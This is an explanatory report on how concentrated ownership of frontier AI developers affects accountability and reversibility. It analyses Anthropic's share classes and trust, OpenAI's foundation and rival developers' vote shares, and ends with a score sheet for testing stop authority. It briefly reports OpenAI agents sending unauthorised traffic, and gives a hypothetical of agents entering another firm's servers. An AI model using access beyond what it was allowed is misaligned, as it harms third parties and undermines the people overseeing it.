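# Concentrated ownership of AI developers: accountability and reversibility under a firm, an individual and a state

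## The question and the ideas it rests on

A handful of organisations, known as frontier AI developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and inside each of them a few people or bodies can make or block the main decisions. If one party controls a developer, the public knows whom to blame when something goes wrong, and a court or minister who wants a system switched off knows who can do it. But that party may be so secure that no vote, lawsuit or election can remove it, and then being able to identify it is of little use. Whether concentrated ownership makes it easier or harder to hold developers to account, and to undo their bad decisions, depends on which effect is larger. The answer may also differ between a company with a working board, a company that one person dominates, and a state.

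### How a frontier model comes about

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or practice tasks through the model on specialised chips, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model.

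A developer can let other people use the model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model quickly or switch it off. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) pointed out that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. He still judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier, such as competition and open science, probably outweighed the added risks at the time, but he acknowledged that this could change.

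Training frontier AI models is expensive, mainly because of compute, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, incurred $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Serving customers accounted for only $2.38 billion of the 2026 total. At least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. By November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with much of the spending extending as far as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred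 by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

These are one company's costs of working at the frontier, not the costs of catching up later. Ball expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so high costs keep newcomers away from the frontier but do not stop them for long from matching last year's capabilities. The number of organisations at the frontier depends on how one defines it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts perhaps four projects, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts five companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, lists six leading developers: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta.

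### Ownership and control

Ownership is the right to a share of a company's profits and value, with or without votes. Control is the power to make or block the company's main decisions, with or without an economic stake. Suppose two sisters inherit equal halves of a bakery, and the will gives only the elder the right to hire, borrow and close the shop. The younger sister receives half the profit but has no say in those decisions. The elder is the controller, the person whose decision prevails when others disagree.

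Anthropic made a similar distinction when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a single special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any profit. The seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. People who buy ordinary shares get an economic stake and one vote per share, but they cannot form a majority against the founders. The founders also own ordinary shares, more than 240 million each according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but their majority comes from the special share, so an investor who looked only at economic stakes would miss it.

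### Accountability and reversibility

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed that an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, board, regulator, legislature or electorate. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the ordinary one, which is often little more than behaving responsibly and which nobody can check.

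The treasurer of a tennis club, for example, presents the accounts once a year to the members, who can question her and vote her out. If she only pinned the accounts to a noticeboard, the members would have transparency, but Bovens would not call it accountability, because no particular body would be examining her. Bovens requires that a sanction be possible, not that the members impose one, and it may be a fine, a resignation, a veto or just a ruined reputation.

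A developer is accountable for a safety report when, for example, a regulator can demand the test results behind it, find them inadequate and impose a fine. Posting the report on a website does not create that accountability. To hold back a system's release, the regulator would also need stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system rather than only advise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) finds that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

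Reversibility is how fully and quickly people can undo a decision and its effects, and how much effort and money that takes. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can withdraw the model the same day, although any harm already done remains. It can't withdraw a model whose weights it has released openly, because downloaded copies will still run after it deletes its own.

Financial commitments can also make a decision hard to reverse. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of it on terms it cannot cancel. The article treats this as a strong incentive against any pause, even one that the company's own safety researchers might recommend. That seems right about the incentive, but a company can still pause if someone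 with the authority to order it is willing to bear the loss.

Accountability and reversibility can each exist without the other. A controller may answer in full for a decision that nobody can undo, and a controller who answers to no one may quickly correct a mistake because it embarrasses him. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor gives its account after the fact. This works well for harm that someone can repair or compensate. The Common Dreams article objects that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all presuppose payment afterwards, which a catastrophe would rule out. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only where somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

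### Two kinds of concentration

People who worry about concentrated power in AI often mean one of two things. Concentration within a developer means that few people or bodies control one developer. Concentration across the field means that few independent developers exist.

Concentration within a developer can differ widely from concentration across the field. A hypothetical country has twelve frontier AI developers of about equal strength, each under a founder who holds all the votes. Its neighbour has a single developer, which thirty universities control jointly and which can release a model only if twenty of them agree. In the first country, concentration is total within each developer but low across the field, and in the second it is the other way round.

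If someone proposes a reckless release at one of the twelve founders' companies, the founder's poor judgement is enough for it to go ahead, because no colleague can overrule him. But customers who lose faith in him can move to eleven other suppliers, and the government can close his company without losing the technology. The thirty universities would be more likely to catch the mistake in debate, but if they missed it, every user in the country would have the same flawed model and no other supplier. A remedy for one kind of concentration may therefore leave the other untouched. Breaking up the universities' developer, for example, would add suppliers but would not require a second person to approve any release.

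Real proposals also mix the two kinds of concentration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches a partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States, that would eventually absorb private frontier training. The paper acknowledges that this would increase concentration, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one, and accepts that it could stifle variety and add bureaucracy. Those effects concern the field as a whole, whereas concentration within the remaining project would depend on its charter, which could give the final decision to one official or spread it over a dozen governments.

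### Three kinds of controller

The first kind of controller is a company governed by a board. The directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. The second is a dominant individual, who can outvote or replace the people who are supposed to check him. He often relies on dual-class shares, which carry different numbers of votes in the same company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in Anthropic's filing, with only one for sale.

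A state can nationalise a private company, taking over the company itself or control of it. It can also take a golden share, a small holding with special powers such as a veto or a board seat. In July 2026, Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was floating the idea that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity. Without special powers, a 5% stake would bring in money for the public but give it almost no say in how the companies are run.

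The kind of controller matters because different rules bind firms, individuals and states. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) contrasts the constitutional limits that constrain states with the fiduciary duties that constrain companies. A shareholder may be able to sue a director, while a citizen who objects to a minister's decision needs an election or a court with the power to review it. An individual who dominates a company is formally subject to company law, but he may choose the directors who would have to enforce it against him.

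Few real developers fit one type. At Anthropic, the founders prevail on general shareholder matters through a special share, but a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so no single founder controls it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Hindustan Times describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Suppliers of that size can have influence without holding any votes. Calling Anthropic board-governed or founder-controlled would be only half right, so it is more useful to ask who prevails on a particular decision, such as a release or the dismissal of the chief executive.

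### Two opposed starting views

One view is that AI is easier to supervise when few owners control it. Ball argues that because a small number of firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law" without a massive expansion of the state. He also expects the leaders' good practices to become a benchmark for other firms. Acting on the developer can also be far more efficient than chasing misuse. In Ball's example, AI agents help criminals commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police could investigate each fraud separately, or the developer could make the model harder to misuse. *From Turing to Tomorrow* makes the related argument that developers, unlike their customers, can adjust training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The paper compares developers with the largest banks, which Britain regulates at source partly because trouble at one of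 them can spread.

The opposing view is that when there are few owners, they become too strong to supervise. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that control over computing power, cloud services, data and distribution can create dependencies that even governments find difficult to escape. People then have no practical way to negotiate, change provider or get a decision reviewed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds a feedback loop in which more data makes better models, better models attract more users, and those users generate more data. Its forecast that such concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse is stronger than its evidence, given how fast older capabilities become cheap. But the worry about supervision does not depend on that forecast. Ball himself warns that frontier firms could wield great influence over politics, and that regulators who know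 less than the firms they oversee find it hard not to defer to them.

The two camps agree on most of the facts but disagree about what happens between seeing a problem and acting on it. A regulator may understand a company well and still not dare to stop it, because hospitals and ministries depend on its models. Public ownership does not settle the matter, since the same worry then applies to the new controller. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, opposes leaving the technology to oligarchs, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes handing it to politicians. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration should explain how influence becomes harmful and why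 the available means of correction fail. That is a fair demand, and people who expect concentration to make supervision easy should likewise show that the means of correction work.

An assessor of concentrated ownership first identifies who controls the AI developer, because testing the wrong party would prove nothing. The assessor then tests whether some forum can question that controller and impose consequences, and whether anyone can undo a bad decision or stop it in time. The next step is to count the rival developers, since rivals may restrain the controller or push it into haste. The assessor can then judge a board, a dominant individual and a state each on its own terms, and choose safeguards that would bind the controller in question. All of these steps are needed to determine when concentrated ownership helps and when it hurts.

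## Finding out who controls an AI developer

Different people can have the final say on different decisions at the same company, so the assessor starts with the decisions rather than a list of shareholders. Six decisions matter most at a frontier AI developer: starting a large training run, releasing a model, publishing its weights, stopping a running system, dismissing the chief executive, and changing the charter, the legal document that sets out who holds which powers.

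### Tracing each decision

For each of the six, the assessor asks who decides, who can veto the decision, and who can replace the decider. A veto can only block a decision. An investor who can veto a takeover, for example, cannot order the company to release a model. The power to replace someone works more slowly but affects more decisions, since a chief executive whom four directors could dismiss will usually consider their wishes even on matters that never reach a vote. The assessor then asks who can replace those directors, and continues up the chain until reaching people whom nobody else can remove, or a large body such as a country's voters.

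In an ordinary company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, shareholders elect the directors, the directors select and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages the staff. Managers normally decide on training runs, releases and shutdowns, but the board can overrule them. Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, and changing the charter usually requires approval from both directors and shareholders.

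A model release at OpenAI involves several bodies. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The commercial company's board can replace Altman, and the foundation appoints and removes every director on that board.

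The assessor should list the people on each body as well as the bodies themselves, because two bodies that look separate on an organisation chart may consist largely of the same people. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that the prospect of profit could dazzle these directors. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which makes his veto more credible.

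A company's charter and its signed agreements with regulators or shareholders are hard for managers to change. Managers can often rewrite a safety policy themselves, so a right that appears only there is weak. Private agreements can matter as much as public ones. If two shareholders have promised to vote the same way, the share register will list two holders even though they effectively vote as one.

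### Counting the votes

Dual-class shares let shareholders with a small stake outvote those with a large one. Suppose a company has 1,100 shares. Its founder owns 100 of them with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 1,000 with one vote each. Each side has 1,000 votes, so the founder has half the votes with about 9.1% of the equity (100/1,100). A larger stake in the ten-vote shares would give him a majority.

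More generally, if the founder owns a fraction *x* of the equity in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, his part of the votes is

*kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*).

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has half the votes when he owns 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity. With twenty votes a share, he needs 1/21, or 4.8%. With ten, he needs 9.1%, and owning 20% gives him 71% of the votes. Non-voting shares lower the threshold because they reduce the number of votes other shareholders hold. If a third of the equity carries no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only about 6.1% of the total equity to reach half.

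A founder with ten-vote shares can still lose his majority. If the company in the example sells another 1,000 ordinary shares, he has 1,000 votes out of 3,000, or a third. He may also lose votes by selling his own shares, since many charters turn a ten-vote share into a one-vote share when it passes to an outsider.

A shareholder with less than half the votes can still decide some outcomes. If a charter change needs two-thirds of the votes, anyone with more than a third can block it. Someone with 40% can win an ordinary vote if fewer than two-thirds of the remaining votes are cast. People may also vote shares that belong to others. Financial Express notes that Dario Amodei's reported holding in Anthropic, the company he runs, includes some shares he votes by proxy.

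Regulators will often encounter companies whose shares carry unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it first filed in October, sets out five classes of common stock, which is a more complicated structure than a split between shares with ten votes and shares with one.

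| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
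| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Amazon and Google have large economic stakes in Anthropic but no general voting rights. Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to an amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. An ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive prevents that for now. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the caps at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon's 14.7% would already exceed its cap, so the two percentages are presumably calculated on different bases.

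If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each. The buyer's voting power would come entirely from other Class A holders, because Class A as a whole cannot hold more than 49.9% of the vote.

The founders' single Class F share has a fixed 50.1% of the general votes, or 501 for every 499 that Class A holders have, so their majority does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. They would also keep it after almost any sale or gift of their own stock. Financial Express lists each founder's reported holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. Asianet Newsable calculates that each dollar on the share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, which implies roughly 13 billion shares in all and a founders' economic stake of around 13%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their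 equity, which would leave them with less than 3% of the company but still 50.1% of the general votes. With ordinary ten-vote shares, they would need 9.1% of the equity to have half the votes.

Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, the limited liability company that holds the Class F share, so any four can decide how the share's votes are cast, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three on a merger, and 60% of Class A votes favour it. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40 and the merger passes, so outside investors may have decided the outcome.

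The number of people needed to direct the share can fall as founders leave. According to Lichtenberg, Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While exactly three remain, any two form a majority, so two people could in principle direct 50.1% of the company's votes.

#### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to elect the trust's directors, and the trust generally has no vote on a merger or a shareholder proposal.

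The trust has five seats, four of which were occupied when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports, based on the company's description, that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This part of the chain of control therefore ends with the trustees, unless someone can override or dissolve the trust.

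Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, NDTV Profit notes, and a company spokesperson said the same in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The directors they elected could do it, so the trustees would have to persuade those directors or replace them with others who would.

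Even the right to fill most board seats may not secure a majority of votes. In early October 2026 loops found that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but in a vote on a contested release he might have prevailed against all three of the trust's directors. An assessor should therefore count the directors who can actually vote as well as the seats that a charter provides.

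The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to place Daniela Amodei on its board nominations and governance committee, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. Its audit and compensation committees have only independent directors. The exemption is narrow, but it gives an insider a say on the committee that would ordinarily be most useful for bringing in outsiders.

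#### After the founders, and without the trust

Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would keep electing a majority of directors after Class F expired. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says the employees' Class E shares would expire with Class F, and expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. KSL explains that companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a newcomer cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting.

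The power to terminate the trust seems to have shifted with the listing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it, a possibility that had worried observers for years. In 2024 the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. When loops read the charter in October 2026, it had no clause letting other shareholders override the trust, and converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that the means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

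According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust under the public company's structure. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, the power to overrule the trust has passed from outside investors to insiders. The founders still cannot use it alone, and Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

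The prospectus also covers the possibility that someone who does not share the mission gains control of Class T. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to KSL. That offers some protection, though new directors would interpret those provisions.

For two of the six decisions, the answers at Anthropic are fairly definite. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust can replace most of the board. Changing the charter requires the agreement of several parties, among whom the founders have by far the most general votes. The other four decisions, about training, releasing, publishing and stopping models, fall to managers under the board's supervision, and the structure is least precise about who can stop a model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that managers must defer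 to the board on a dangerous release. Before the listing, the trust had a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gave its directors time to object but not a veto.

### Protecting the mission or entrenching the founders

One argument for Anthropic's structure is that a public benefit corporation can weigh more than price when someone offers to buy it. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's offer without breaching their fiduciary duties, because it was so high, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. A buyer of Anthropic would also have to win over the founders, who can defeat any proposal that needs a majority of general votes.

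The same protection applies to slower kinds of pressure. Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and leaders whom shareholders could replace might not dare to do so. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That is the company's judgement of its own leaders. The newspaper makes a fairer point in Anthropic's favour, that its listing spreads power among seven people while SpaceX's recent listing concentrated it in one man.

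Supporters of founder control could also cite Ritter's finding, which Lichtenberg reports, that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But this gap may exist because the most promising founders are the ones who can insist on extra votes, and share prices do not measure how safely a company handles dangerous technology.

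The argument against this structure is that the clauses that block a bad buyer also protect a bad founder from removal. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors, and that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. As long as at least four founders vote together, they cannot lose a general vote. An arrangement like this, which keeps a controller in place whatever others think of its conduct, is called entrenchment.

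The trust is supposed to provide the missing check, but its independence is hard to judge. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and none of the four trustees is known mainly for technical work on AI risk. His view may still be too harsh, since a former central banker may be better at resisting pressure than a machine-learning specialist.

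Other critics worry that such guardians might do too much. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* summarises a paper on people who appoint themselves to protect a company's mission and can override its investors. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with such powers. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, divestments and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had cost investors billions, and the outcome was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

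This is a useful warning, but the paper identifies only three companies with such guardians, too few to show how often they fail. The Ben & Jerry's case also suggests that guardians are most likely to lose when someone else keeps the power to override them. At Anthropic, if thezvi is right, the founders and employees have that power.

Anthropic's structure seems to protect it well against outsiders but much less well against insiders' mistakes. The founders can refuse a hostile buyer or an impatient fund manager. But if four founders talk themselves into a reckless release, shareholders can do nothing, and the four directors the trust elects would have to be willing to stop people who helped choose the first trustees.

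### Vote shares at five other developers

The same questions have simpler answers at most of Anthropic's rivals. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. Alphabet owns Google and Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Controlling holder | Share of votes | Who can remove the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the equity | Appoints and removes all directors, whatever its share of general votes | The commercial board, whose members the foundation can replace |
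| SpaceX | Elon Musk | A majority | In practice nobody but Musk, who is chief executive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A majority, through ten-vote shares | Formally the board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half together, through ten-vote shares | The board, whose members the two can replace if they agree |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, the founder | A majority, through companies he controls | In practice nobody but Liang |

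Exact percentages change whenever a company issues shares or a founder sells some, so an assessor should confirm each majority in the latest filing. American listed companies publish the holdings of their directors and largest shareholders in a proxy statement, which they send out before each annual meeting. DeepSeek is a private Chinese company and publishes no such statement, so an assessor has to piece its ownership together from company registers and press reports, which may miss private agreements.

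Vote shares alone do not show whether a company's controlling holder is also its chief executive. At Meta and SpaceX he is, so he can dismiss the board members responsible for overseeing him. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not one of its two controlling holders, and they could have him dismissed. At OpenAI, the foundation's power comes from its right to appoint directors and does not depend on how much stock it owns.

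### Control without shares

A party without votes can still block a developer's decisions, and cloud providers are the most obvious example. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. It may also pay up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda.

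A developer's promise to pay a supplier does not by itself give the supplier a say in the developer's decisions. Google cannot use such a contract to order Anthropic to release a model, and it would lose an enormous customer if the two fell out. The supplier's influence comes from the developer's dependence on it. A supplier can delay a training run by refusing extra capacity, or take a hosted model offline by suspending service. The developer is most vulnerable when it needs more computing power quickly. Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that $5 billion of short-term compute helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026.

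A developer that can't cancel its payments to a supplier has a reason not to pause, but the assessor should record this as pressure on whoever makes the decision, not as control by the supplier.

Lenders can gain a more direct say in a company's decisions. Loan agreements often contain covenants, which restrict further borrowing, asset sales or a change of ownership. If the company breaks one, the lender may be able to demand early repayment, and the company then needs the lender's permission for decisions it used to make alone. This matters more to a developer that is short of cash than to Anthropic, which had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Amazon is a lender to Anthropic through convertible notes, as well as a shareholder and a supplier, so a register that shows only its non-voting shares greatly understates its position.

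Large customers have similar influence. Suppose a defence ministry accounts for 40% of a developer's revenue and threatens to leave unless the developer removes a safeguard. The ministry has no vote, but managers may find it harder to refuse than a shareholder with a 10% stake. American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of revenue. This gives the assessor a starting point, although the company does not always have to name the customer.

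Licences can give an outsider a veto. A developer may depend on another company's software or patents, or on a government's permission to buy advanced chips. If whoever grants the licence can withdraw it at will, they can stop whatever it permits. A partner may also have an exclusive right to sell a model, so the developer cannot offer it elsewhere without the partner's consent.

A prospectus or annual report contains some evidence of most of these powers. The assessor should read the sections on purchase commitments, material contracts, debt and dealings with related parties, looking for clauses on exclusivity, consent, termination and change of control. The assessor should also read the risk factors, where a company has a legal incentive to disclose that it depends on one supplier. If the company is private, a regulator may have to demand the contracts themselves.

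The most useful questions about each contract are what the other party could do tomorrow without the developer's agreement and how long the developer would need to replace that party. Suppose a developer trains all its models with one cloud provider, which can end the contract on two months' notice, and moving the work elsewhere would take nine months. The provider owns no shares in the developer and cannot dismiss anyone there, but it could halt training for seven months. The assessor should therefore record it as holding a veto over training runs.

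## Testing whether the controller can be held to account

Once an assessor knows who has the final say at an AI developer, they need to find out whether anyone can hold that person or body to account. Companies often answer this question with documents, such as a safety policy or a report on a new model. Even if these documents are complete and honest, the controller may still be free to ignore everyone who reads them.

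### What disclosure leaves out

Under Bovens's definition, a controller is accountable only if a forum can question and judge them, and they may then face consequences. The controller must also feel obliged to take part, rather than free to choose what to explain and to whom.

Suppose a developer publishes a list of safety incidents every quarter. In one entry, it reports that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, briefly entered another firm's servers, and it classes the incident as minor. The other firm disagrees and asks for the activity logs, but the developer refuses. The developer has disclosed the incident, but nobody can make it defend the word "minor". If the other firm sues and a judge orders the developer to produce the logs, explain the classification and pay for the damage, all of Bovens's elements of accountability are present. The list was still useful, because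 without it the other firm might never have known it had a case.

The body that exposes misconduct need not be the one that punishes it. Bovens points out that ombudsmen usually cannot enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. If a safety evaluator has no formal powers, an assessor should therefore ask who acts on its reports before judging it ineffective.

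Several forums may watch the same controller and still miss the decision that matters, because each judges by its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether a developer broke the law, an auditor checks its accounts, and shareholders ask whether it spends their money well. The controller could satisfy all three without anyone asking whether a model was safe to release.

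### Whether anyone can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in October 2026. They ask whether an identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and whether that person has something to lose by failing to act.

Any of these abilities may be missing. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, a person with full authority to stop those agents would have had little reason to do so.

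Rosenbacke and colleagues want each answer to include a named decision-maker, a date, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They call an untested stop authority "a claim, not a fact", and illustrate this with an example from banking. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

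However, more stops do not necessarily mean better supervision. Monthly interventions may reflect a vigilant supervisor or a careless developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. They would also judge whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, because punishing every bad outcome encourages people to avoid difficult cases, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

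The test remains a proposal. The paper draws it from older practices such as refereeing and bank supervision, and offers no data on whether developers that pass it cause less harm. Three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in seeing the test adopted. The demand for a tested shutdown procedure still seems sensible, since a developer can run a drill at modest cost and an outsider can observe it.

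### Six questions for a score sheet

An assessor can combine the two approaches into six questions, worded identically for every developer. The answers may differ between decisions, so each decision, such as a model release or the dismissal of the chief executive, needs its own answer sheet.

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | A named person or body, with the date its authority began | "The leadership team" |
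| Who must be told? | A duty to inform a specific body before the decision | A public notice on the day of release |
| Who can question? | A power to demand documents and answers | An invitation to comment |
| Who can stop? | A written power to halt, which somebody has used or tested | A right to recommend delay |
| Who can remove the controller? | A body that can act without the controller's consent | Directors whom the controller can dismiss |
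| What happened the last time someone tried? | A record of the challenge, its result and what became of the challenger | A description of the procedure |

On each of the first five questions, a developer scores 0 if there is no answer or only the controller holds the power, 1 if an arrangement exists on paper, and 2 if there is evidence that it works in practice. On the last question, a developer scores 0 if the controller ignored or punished the challenger, 1 if the controller heard the challenge and gave reasons for rejecting it, and 2 if the challenge changed the decision and the challenger suffered no penalty. If nobody has challenged the controller, the assessor should write "untested" rather than guess.

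Suppose a founder runs a developer and holds 60% of its votes. Records show that he personally approves every release, which scores 2. His head of safety receives the test results a week before each release, and outside evaluators regularly obtain the documents they ask for, so the next two answers also score 2. The head of safety can halt a release, and last year she delayed one by three weeks, which scores 2 as well. But nobody can remove the founder, and he dismissed her a month after the delay, so the last two answers both score 0.

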